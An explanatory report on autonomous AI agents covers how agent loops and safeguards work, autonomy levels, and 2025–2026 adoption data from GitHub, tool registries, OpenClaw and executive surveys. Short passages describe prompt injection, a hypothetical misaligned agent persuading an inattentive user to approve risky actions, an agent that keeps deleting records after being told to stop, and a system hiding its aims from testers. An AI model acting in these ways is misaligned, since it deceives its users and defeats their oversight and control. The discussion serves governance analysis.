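# Autonomous AI agents and the pace of governance: a present problem or a preview of later risk?

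## What AI agents are and what is in dispute

An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model with access to software tools, that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings. A user states the result they want, such as a repaired program or a booked holiday, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out, often without anyone approving each one. The idea is old. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) starts its history with a metal mouse, built by Claude Shannon by 1950, that found its way through a maze by trial and error. Agents that run on language models are much newer, and their use has grown quickly since 2025. Some people hold that these agents already create a governance problem, whatever happens with more advanced AI. Others think the main danger lies in far more capable systems, and that the failures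 of today's agents are at most a guide to how those systems might fail.

The term "AI agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two leading companies' descriptions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that follows a fixed script could meet the first description but not the second. Toner and colleagues treat "agentic" as a matter of degree, which rises with the complexity of the goal and the setting, the amount of independent planning, and the extent to which the system acts directly instead of advising. Any count of agents requires a cutoff, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set one to decide which products to include. Among other things,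 a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and to change things on a computer as well as read them.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. (Tests are small programs that check whether a larger one behaves as it should.) According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent would probably run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Nobody writes this sequence in advance, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. If the tests still fail, the agent starts another round from the new error message.

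Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the same cycle works in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder and current permissions. The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

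The model produces only text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into actions. Early experiments with this set-up mostly got stuck, but Toner and colleagues thought the experiments were important because they showed that the gap between writing text and taking actions may be much smaller than people had assumed.

The set-up also lets a person intervene, because the harness can pause between the model's request and its execution. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness waits for approval before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). In plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes a plan without editing the source files. The user can press Escape at any point to cancel the running call, or type a correction that the model receives before its next step. Afterwards, the user can restore the files to an earlier snapshot.

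These safeguards have gaps, which Anthropic's guide largely acknowledges. The snapshots cover only file changes, so they cannot reverse what an agent has done to a remote database or a live service. In a long session, the harness compresses the conversation into a summary that may omit detailed early instructions, so a prohibition the user typed at the start may be missing from the prompt two hundred steps later. Step-by-step approval is also no longer the usual default. Recent versions of Claude Code open interactive terminal sessions in an "auto" mode, in which a classifier (an automatic filter) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

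Booking a trip follows the same loop. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, written before such consumer products had appeared, describes a hypothetical agent that books flights, restaurants and lodging to suit a user's known preferences and tries another airline when the best flight is full. It makes sense for the user to approve the booking just before payment, because buying a non-refundable ticket, unlike changing a file, can't be reversed by restoring a snapshot.

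### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but it lacks the part of the loop that carries out actions. Its words can upset or mislead a reader directly, but faulty code does no damage until somebody runs it, and a bad medical suggestion does no physical harm unless a patient follows it. According to Staufer and colleagues, chatbots often cause harm when users act on their output, while agents can cause it directly. In an example from Toner and colleagues, a chatbot that suggests hacking tactics affects the world only through what the intruder then does, whereas an agent could carry out an entire intrusion on one instruction. Using an agent instead of a chatbot removes a person who might have spotted an error or reconsidered the plan.

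A single product can be both a chatbot and an agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, answers questions and operates websites from one interface, and Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not anticipate which requests will trigger real actions. An agent without a body can also do a lot in the physical world by ordering goods or hiring people through online platforms.

### Tools, protocols and skills

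A tool is a function that an agent can call to read data or change something outside itself, such as sending an email or editing a file. Developers used to write a separate connection for every data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced, replaces these with a single connection, which its website compares to a USB-C port. The owner of a service runs an MCP server, which offers one or more tools, and any compatible agent can find and call them. Anthropic donated the standard to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025 (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). Staufer and colleagues examined 30 products and found that 20 supported MCP.

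MCP leaves user approval largely to whoever builds the application. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, there "should" always be a human able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and the document prescribes no particular way of involving the user. The agent's other protections may not extend to these tools either. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

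A skill is simpler. It is a file of written instructions that tells an agent how to do a particular task with its tools, and it is often available from a public registry. In the format described on the Agent Skills website, the file sits in a folder that may also hold scripts for the agent to run. The agent first loads only the skill's name and description, then adds the full instructions to its prompt when a task matches. Whoever writes a skill therefore helps steer the agent. An attacker can also try to steer it through prompt injection, which means planting text in a page, email or file so that the agent reads it and treats it as an instruction.

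### Levels of autonomy

Two agents with the same model and the same tools can differ greatly in how much they do on their own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. The paper illustrates every level with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

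| Level | User's role | Division of work | The report on generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | The user chooses the sources; the agent suggests searches and summarises |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The user edits the draft plan, delegates the reading and keeps the data analysis |
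| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads; the user gives feedback and preferences | The agent asks which literature to explore further; the user comments on the findings |
| L4 | Approver | The user only resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent picks the datasets; the user supplies a password and confirms the format |
| L5 | Observer | The user can watch the logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent produces the finished report alone |

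Such scales have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels and traces the approach to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. It cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on a scale.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from both capability and agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Agency depends partly on the tools available. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Developers therefore choose an agent's level of autonomy and could choose a lower one.

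The scale fits real products imperfectly. Claude Code's auto mode needs very little from the user, which suggests L4 or L5, but the user can still redirect it at any moment, which an L5 agent by definition doesn't allow. A single level can't show both how often an agent needs a person and how easily a person can step in. The test that Feng and colleagues sketch for assigning a level has a related weakness. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent reaches a set success rate, and the amount of help needed determines the level. An agent that runs unsupervised but does its work badly would therefore be assigned a low level.

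Staufer and colleagues place chat assistants mostly at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. The level of a business platform changes between setup and use. A person configures the agent in detail, but once deployed it may respond to a new email or a database change with no human involvement.

That last arrangement splits responsibility between a developer, which builds the model or the agent, and a deployer, which uses it for itself or its customers. There may be more than one developer. HubSpot, a business software company, offers agents that run on OpenAI's models, and its customers put them to work by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of the platform and the business, in which neither fully controls or can see into the other's contribution.

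### AGI, misalignment and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, and Scientific American uses a stricter one, under which the system can outperform humans on any cognitive task, so a predicted date for AGI under one definition does not apply to the other. OpenAI has listed agents as the third of five steps towards AGI. The same products can therefore come up in arguments about both current business software and the long-term goal of AI development.

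Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, which is different from incompetence. At the workshop behind their report, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Nothing in that episode suggests that the agent had an aim of its own. As an example of misalignment, Feng and colleagues describe how an L4 agent whose objective conflicts with its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Incidents are hard to interpret because a single bad action can look the same from outside whether it results from misalignment or incompetence.

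Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of neural networks, told Scientific American that there is "a really clear path" from agents that are good at planning to loss of control.

### Three questions in one debate

People who disagree about agents are often answering different questions. One is whether deployed agents already create problems that existing oversight does not handle. Such a shortfall is a governance gap, the difference between what people use agents to do and what rules, oversight and liability effectively cover. Gillian Hadfield, an AI governance expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that nobody had built the infrastructure to fit agents into the rules that keep markets working. For example, who is accountable if an agent signs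 a contract for a company and then breaks its terms? Evidence about laws, contracts and incidents can show whether such gaps exist, without a forecast of AGI.

Whether today's problems are of the same kind as the feared later ones is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing their causes. If an agent deletes a firm's customer records and the firm, the developer and the employee who typed the request all deny responsibility, there is a governance gap. The gap would exist even if the agent had followed its instructions exactly. A clearer liability law would close it but would do nothing about a system that conceals its aims from its testers. If the agent kept deleting records after the employee told it to stop, that would also be a present problem, but it would look more like the later danger. Even then, a firm that can still cut off the agent's access has not lost control, and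 it would matter whether a more capable model would do the same thing more effectively or not do it at all.

People also disagree about whether present harms or later risks should get the limited attention of researchers, regulators and legislators first. The answer depends on how large and how likely each harm is, how soon it may come, how many people already work on it and how much early work would help. One person might accept that agents cause real trouble today, and even that this trouble is an early form of the later danger, but still put the later danger first because it is so much larger. Another might agree about the size but start with today's agents because regulators can test their methods on them now. More evidence of present harm would not by itself settle their disagreement.

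Four positions recur in the debate:

- Agents are a present problem in their own right, which needs governing whether or not AGI ever arrives.
- Today's failures are a preview of something worse, because more capable systems will fail in the same ways with graver results.
- The failures are real but a minor matter beside AGI, which should have first claim on attention.
- Agents pose an ordinary technology risk, which law, engineering and insurance can absorb as they have absorbed others.

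Some of these positions can be true together. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop may be a present problem for the firm that runs it and a preview of later risk for everyone else. The preview and ordinary-risk positions are harder to combine because they differ on whether the methods that control today's failures will still work on more capable systems.

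## How fast agents are spreading

Whether law, engineering and insurance can adapt to agents depends partly on how quickly agents spread. Nobody knows how many agents there are, because most run on private computers or inside companies. Researchers therefore count what agents leave behind or need in order to work: signatures on code, downloads of tools, skills in public registries, and control panels that respond to a scan of the internet. Consulting firms survey executives. The results differ widely, mostly because each method counts a different thing, and several methods cover mainly programmers and other early enthusiasts.

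### Coding agents on GitHub

The best evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it keeps a public history of each project's commits. A commit is a saved batch of changes with an author and a short message. To add commits to the main version of a project, a programmer usually opens a pull request, which is a proposal that others can review. Coding agents often put their names on the commits and pull requests they make.

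*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these traces tool by tool. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md when a session starts, and several other agents read one called AGENTS.md, so a project that contains either file has probably had an agent set up in it. Some developers keep such files private by naming them in .gitignore, a list of files to leave out of the shared version, but the entry in that list is also a trace. In commits, an agent may name itself as co-author or appear as the author under its own email address. Agents that work through pull requests tend to label their branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the tool's name, such as "codex/" or "devin/".

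The mix of traces varies a lot between tools, so counting commits alone would make it look as if hardly anybody used Codex. In October 2025, a search for Claude Code's usual email address returned about 2.7 million commits, while a search for Codex's returned 305. A search for the tools' default branch labels returned 2.1 million matches for Codex and about 20,700 for Claude Code.

In *Agentic Much?*, the same researchers (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) combined all these signs in a survey of 128,018 projects and found that 22.20% showed at least one trace of a coding agent on 21 February 2026. When they repeated the analysis in early April, the share had reached 26.46%. This rise of about four percentage points in six weeks is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of speed, since the method and nearly all the projects stayed the same. An earlier version of the work had put the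 figure between 15% and 20%.

This kind of count can hardly go down, though, because one signed commit since January 2025 makes a project an adopter, even if its developers disliked the result and never used an agent again. The 26.46% is therefore the share of projects that have tried an agent, and the share that relies on one must be smaller.

The April figure is also the conservative estimate. Of the older projects with agent files, only 64.66% had a commit attributable to an agent, which suggests that commits reveal agent use in roughly two-thirds of the projects that have it. Another 15,015 projects had signed commits but no agent files. If commits reveal agents equally often in projects without files, those 15,015 represent about 23,222 projects (15,015 divided by 0.6466), and the total rises to 32.89%. That assumption is a guess, because people who leave no agent files may also switch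 signatures off, in which case even the higher figure is too low, or they may use agents less.

The share is far higher among newer projects. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, applied the same method to 12,794 projects started after 29 August 2025 and found traces in 71.83% of them, or 76.15% on the higher estimate. Among projects with agent files, about 42% of the newer ones also had an agent's mark on more than a fifth of their commits, compared with about 20% of the older ones.

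The 72% figure covers only new projects with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars (a star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can give), not all new software. Older projects had years to meet these thresholds, while the newer ones had about seven months at most. An agent makes it much easier to write 5,000 lines in that time, so the thresholds favour projects that agents helped to write and leave out many that people were writing slowly by hand. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias.

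The subjects of the newer projects are skewed in the same direction. Their most common topic labels include "mcp", "ai-agents", "openclaw" and "claude-code", so many of these developers were using agents to build things for agents. One individual had 110 projects with agent traces, more than Microsoft had in the same sample. Within the sample, the share with agent files was about 72% among the youngest projects and 44% among those about half a year old. This difference may mean that adoption was still accelerating, but the youngest projects had also had the least time to reach 100 commits, so the bias from the thresholds should be strongest among them.

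The count may also miss some agent use. The median commit that appeared to be a person's own work added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the newer ones. Robbes and colleagues think it implausible that people began writing three times as much per commit, and they suspect that much of this work came from agents that left no signature. Claude Code has a setting that turns its signature off, and some other agents may never add one. The 72% may therefore be too low for the projects in the sample but still too high for new projects in general.

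A more recent count avoids the problem of young projects. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) covers every GitHub project that, on 16 October 2026, had at least 1,000 stars, was recently active and was written mainly in one of thirteen programming languages. The researchers collected agent instructions from 5,998 of these 22,854 projects, or about 26%. They looked only for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md in the top folder, so they missed projects whose only traces of agents were in other tools' files or in commits. In the April study, about 12% of the older projects had visible agent files of any kind. Some of the difference may be growth over six months, but the October projects were also more popular and more active, and popular projects were already more likely to use agents in April. It is not known how much of the difference is due to each.

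Most established projects still show no visible use of agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats that point in October, but it relies on the earlier work by Robbes and colleagues rather than a new count of GitHub as a whole. The same activity sounds much bigger when measured in pull requests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) mentions nearly a million by agents in 2025 across more than 100,000 popular projects, which is an average of fewer than ten per project that year.

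### Tools that act

GitHub data shows agents writing software. To find out what else people equip them to do, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used a language model to sort the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Fourteen people each checked 100 labels and agreed with the model on 81%.

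The number of tools grew about 36-fold, from 4,888 in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. They were only 36% of the tools available over the whole period, so developers downloaded them more often, on average, than other tools. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Among servers published by registered companies, the share of action tools rose even more, from 21% to 71%.

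Download counts can differ greatly from actual use, however. The figures come from two public libraries of software packages, which record each installation but not what the agent does afterwards. A company that tests its software 100 times a day, each time on a fresh virtual computer that installs a browser tool, adds about 3,000 downloads a month even if its agent never opens a web page. A programmer who installs the same tool once and uses it all day adds one. The figures leave out people who switch on a ready-made connector in Claude's chat interface, as well as tools that run on a remote server.

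Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The libraries count downloads per server, and a server usually offers several tools, so Stein treats each download as one use of every tool on it. If a server has ten action tools and one for reading, a single download adds ten uses to the action count, even if the agent only reads. So the 65% isn't the share of agents' operations that change something. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

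The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The starting figure of 27% is based on very few downloads, because Anthropic had only just released MCP, and a handful of popular browser tools could account for much of the later rise. But people usually install browser control to use it, and the same shift appears among companies' own servers. As a small example, the number of public servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, although publishing such a tool does not mean that anyone has trusted an agent with money.

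Agents are also helping to build the tools. Of the MCP servers that appeared in January 2025, 6% showed signs of AI assistance within their first month. By February 2026 the share was 62%, and Claude Code accounted for most of the AI-assisted servers. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if it had at least one trace of the sort Robbes and colleagues looked for, so the term covers anything from one signed commit to a server that an agent wrote entirely.

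Some of this rise probably comes from better visibility. Earlier coding assistants completed lines inside the programmer's editor and left no mark on the finished code. A programmer who switched from one to Claude Code would change from "no AI" to "AI-assisted" in the data despite having used AI all along. Still, if agents can write tools for other agents, the supply of tools no longer depends on how many hours human programmers have. Stein points out that this could eventually make the method useless, because an agent that writes a tool whenever it needs one has no reason to publish it, and public counts could fall while use rises.

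### The OpenClaw boom

OpenClaw shows how fast a single product can spread and how soon its growth can slow. It is a free assistant that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and can act on files, email and other accounts. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built the first version as a weekend project in November 2025. The assistant was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026, just as it went viral.

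Its GitHub stars grew in phases, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026): about 15,000 a day for four days, 6,600 a day through February, 4,000 a day for most of March during a wave of interest in China, and fewer than 1,000 a day after that. The total passed 360,000 in late April. Giving a star takes one click and doesn't require installing anything, so the count measures attention.

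Skills take more effort to publish. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted the listings on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, at three points in time. The daily rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Date in 2026 | Skills listed | Net increase per day since the previous count | New listings per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | 33,399 | – | – |
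| 22 June | 65,175 | about 349 | about 375 |
| 14 July | 68,096 | about 133 | about 206 |

The registry grew by 31,776 listings between the March and June counts. That is 349 a day over the 91.11-day interval Xiong and Zhang give, or 338 a day over the 94 days between the calendar dates. In the next 22 days the registry grew by 2,921, or 133 a day, so daily net growth fell by more than 60%.

Net growth is the number of new listings minus the number that disappeared. Of the listings visible in June, 31,031 dated from before the March count and 34,144 were new. Of those visible in July, 63,574 had already been there in June and 4,522 were new. New listings therefore fell 45%, from about 375 a day to 206. The rest of the slowdown came from skills disappearing faster, at about 73 a day in the later period compared with 26 in the earlier one. Neither period's figures include skills that appeared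 and disappeared between two counts. The first gap between counts was four times as long as the second, so more skills were probably missed in it, and publishing may have fallen more steeply than these figures show.

A three-month average also understates the peak. Among the skills still visible in June, 26,229 dated from March, or about 846 a day, and 14,994 from April, or 500 a day. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gives only a rough figure for the start of the boom, at least 5,705 skills in the registry in early February. The registry then grew nearly sixfold by 20 March. The boom therefore took off in February, peaked in March and had mostly subsided by July, although the registry was still growing.

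The publishing of skills peaked, but their use may have followed a different course. The June listings had 62 million downloads in total, but half had 515 or fewer each, and the most popular tenth accounted for 47% of the total. More than three quarters had neither a star nor a comment. Thousands of people probably published a skill in the excitement of March that few others ever relied on. Work on OpenClaw itself peaked later, with 16,832 commits in May and 7,124 in June.

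Skill publishing may also have moved to other marketplaces. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that skill marketplaces together offered over a million skills by May. If that is right, ClawHub held less than a tenth of them, and its slowdown is weak evidence about the rest. But the marketplaces may list many of the same skills, so the total could be inflated.

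While Xiong and Zhang were working, ClawHub's public archive of skill files went offline and the text of user comments disappeared from the site, so nobody can collect the March data again.

### Accounts, owners and exposed servers

Moltbook is the clearest example of a headline figure that depends on what is counted. It is a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post and people watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and within 72 hours it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. According to Weidener and colleagues, the security company Wiz then found that only about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how quickly accounts could be created, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

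The figure of 1.5 million agents joining in three days is a count of accounts, which need not correspond to separate, active programs. The 17,000 owners are a better guide to how many people had taken an interest. For a question about traffic or spam, the useful number would be the accounts that posted. One study that Weidener and colleagues review collected about 39,000 posts from 14,490 agents, though it covered only a sample of the site.

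Counts of OpenClaw installations disagree even more. Security companies constantly scan for exposed installations, which accept connections from the internet and so respond to scans. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports that Bitsight, one of these companies, had seen almost 1,000 exposed installations by 27 January and then observed more than 30,000 between that day and 8 February. SecurityScorecard, another of these companies, reported over 15,200 exposed control panels. Li and colleagues, drawing on public trackers, report more than 500,000 internet-facing installations in late March.

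Some of the jump from 1,000 to 30,000 is growth, as Bitsight's daily scans found 177% more installations on 28 January than on the day before. But the counting method changed at the same time. The lower figure came from a general survey of the internet that takes a long time to complete, and the higher one from a dedicated daily scan for OpenClaw. The 30,000 also counts every distinct installation that appeared on any of the thirteen days. Cruz notes that people were constantly setting up installations and taking them down, so fewer were online on any one day, and a person who tried three servers in a week might count three times.

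Scans also miss some installations. Bitsight's daily scan checked only OpenClaw's default port (the numbered channel on which a program listens), so it missed anyone who had chosen another. More importantly, scans can't detect an installation on a laptop that accepts only local connections, the safer setup. An exposure count includes only installations reachable from the internet, so it could fall because users had become more careful, even while the number of users kept rising.

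The figure of 500,000 deserves particular caution. Li and colleagues give it both for installations running anywhere and for installations exposed to the internet. Both can be true only if nearly every installation was exposed, which is unlikely for software that many people run at home. They also report more than three million monthly users, or about six per installation, although OpenClaw is meant to be a personal assistant. At least one of these numbers is probably mislabeled. The evidence supports tens of thousands of exposed installations by early February and probably many more by spring, but it isn't enough to establish how many people use OpenClaw.

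### Agents inside companies

Surveys of executives suggest that companies are adopting agents more slowly than programmers are. In McKinsey's yearly survey, published in August as *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, meaning they had begun to spread them through the organisation. The share was 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, it stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents.

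The large companies' rise of 13 points in a year is slower than the rise of four points in six weeks on GitHub, but the two figures measure different things. One signed commit is enough to count on GitHub, while a company that says it is scaling agents has had to pay for them, connect them to its systems and persuade its staff to use them. A difference in measurement less easily explains the flat figure for smaller firms, which comes from the same survey and question as the figure for large companies. This suggests that the growth in companies' use of agents in 2026 came mostly from those with the money and the technical staff.

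Adoption rates in other surveys vary widely, depending on how much use they require. PYMNTS, which publishes business news and research, found in November that 89% of large US companies used agentic AI. But 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and a system that can only look things up would not have qualified for the index by Staufer and colleagues. In a survey by the consulting and outsourcing company Genpact, reported in EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026), 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% said they used them broadly and consistently across the company.

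Even fewer companies meet stricter definitions of agent use. According to Inc. Russia, about 15% of 501 executives told Deloitte that their companies used several agents in a coordinated way at scale, while 43% were expanding their use and 42% were testing a small number. These shares add up to 100%, so the survey seems to have left out companies with no agents. It shows how far companies with agents have got, but not how many companies have them. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports that 9% of over 1,300 executives surveyed by the IT company Tata Consultancy Services said their companies had agents that could safely coordinate work across different company applications.

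These figures rely on executives' answers about organisations they can see only partly, and each executive decides what "agent" and "scale" mean. Genpact, Deloitte, McKinsey and Tata Consultancy Services also sell help with adopting AI, which could bias the results in either direction. A consultant can use a high figure to argue that a client's competitors are ahead, or a low one to argue that most companies are getting adoption wrong. The comparison over time within McKinsey's survey is more useful than any single percentage.

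Cost and difficulty seem to be slowing the spread of agents. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, said that when 32,000 of the company's employees began working with agents, nobody knew how much computing they would use, and the bill rose with use. Each manager now has a budget. Patel also said that technically skilled people took to OpenClaw quickly but that it was too complicated for everyone else, Inc. Russia reports. If he is right, the GitHub and OpenClaw figures describe the people who find agents easiest to use, and are a poor guide to how quickly an insurance office or a school would adopt agents.

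Official figures also miss what employees do on their own. Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw had no customers among the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. But OpenClaw is free, so an employee can install it without the company becoming a customer. Cruz traced exposed installations to organisations in healthcare, finance and government, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that some were running on company networks. Executives who tell surveyors that their company has no agents may therefore be unaware of the ones employees have installed.

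### Judging the pace without a census

*Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026) confirms that nobody has measured how common it is for staff to run agents without permission. It presents a program that looks for signs of an agent on a company's computers, such as a process that communicates with a language model and also runs commands. So far the researchers have tested it on imitation agents. They propose to run it silently on a group of real users for a few weeks, after informing and consulting staff, and to report only totals. That would show how common unauthorised agents are in one organisation.

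Incident reports can't show how fast agents are spreading. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly reported failures, warns that its counts depend on who publishes. One research website supplies the largest block of records, and companies that regularly disclose failures look worse than companies that disclose none. Reported incidents could double because there are twice as many agents, because agents fail twice as often, or because another website starts reporting failures.

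The evidence still shows that agents spread quickly among open-source programmers in early 2026, because the share rose in nearly the same projects when measured by the same method. Developers were also installing more tools that let agents act. A single product's boom can pass within months. New OpenClaw skills arrived at 846 a day in March but at only about a quarter of that rate in July, so a review team hired for March's volume would have been about four times too large. Anyone who calls agents a present problem needs to show that they are in heavy use now, and these findings show that for software development.

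These figures don't give the number of agents in the world or a growth rate for the whole economy, and they can't be combined to produce either, because projects with an agent file, downloads, skills and executives' answers have no common unit. The evidence is thinnest where an agent's mistakes could hurt people who never chose to use one. Stein found a few public tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones, and cautions that private systems may go further. Public data don't show even roughly how many hospitals or tax advisers use such tools.

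## How much agents do without human approval

The risk agents pose depends less on how many there are than on which actions they take, whether a person checks those actions first, and whether anyone can undo them. A thousand agents that can only search a staff directory can do less damage than one that can delete a company's live database without asking anybody.

AI developers have the best evidence on this because they hold records of what their customers' agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sets of records. One comes from Claude Code, where researchers could follow whole sessions to see how long the agent worked, whether it needed approval and when the user interrupted. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their products. The API sample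 covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link one call to the next, so it shows individual actions without the sequences they belong to.

For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude read the records for them. For each API call, Claude estimated from the context how risky the action was, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo it. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, although some customers may have people review the work later, outside the records. The study covers one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering.

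### How long agents work alone

Anthropic measured how long each turn in Claude Code lasts, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base changed the mix of sessions, and that people returning from holidays may have replaced hobby projects with narrower work tasks.

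The near-doubling therefore applies to a very small share of use. Turn length is also only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same unsupervised work in less time.

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that users' trust and ambition were growing too. But steady growth doesn't show how much unused capability remains. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, also reads Anthropic's chart as showing a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, which would suggest that new models do affect the length of turns.

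Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that people can intervene less without getting worse results, but it doesn't establish a gap between capability and use, because the employees may have had less to correct as the agent improved.

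### Why time horizons and session lengths differ

The study also compares its figures with those of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, but the two figures can't be compared directly to show how much of the model's ability people were using, because METR's is based on human working time and the turn length is the time Claude spent working.

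That conclusion would be wrong, because the five hours are a person's working time and the 42 minutes are the agent's. If Claude took 30 minutes to do a job that would take a programmer five hours, the job would use the model's full time horizon but appear in Anthropic's data as a 30-minute turn. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable but still concludes that together they suggest users grant less autonomy than models can handle.

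METR's figure also comes from an idealised setting, in which nobody interacts with the model and mistakes have no real consequences, and it is based on a 50% success rate. A company using an agent to move its payroll records to a new system needs a much higher success rate, and would have to give the agent shorter or easier jobs to get it. Some of the apparent overhang may therefore be sensible caution.

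*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) allows a somewhat better comparison because it also measures tasks in human time. It uses a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the work that users gave to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In May 2026, 25.6% of the sampled individual users made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours, up from 2.1% some months earlier. If the estimates are roughly right, by May many people were asking for work well beyond Opus 4.5's horizon, and any overhang in February may have shrunk.

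But a user needs only one large request in a month to count toward that 25.6%, and the figure doesn't show whether Codex finished the job. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the research, calls the estimates "directional rather than exact" and says they come from a sample of 0.1% of users.

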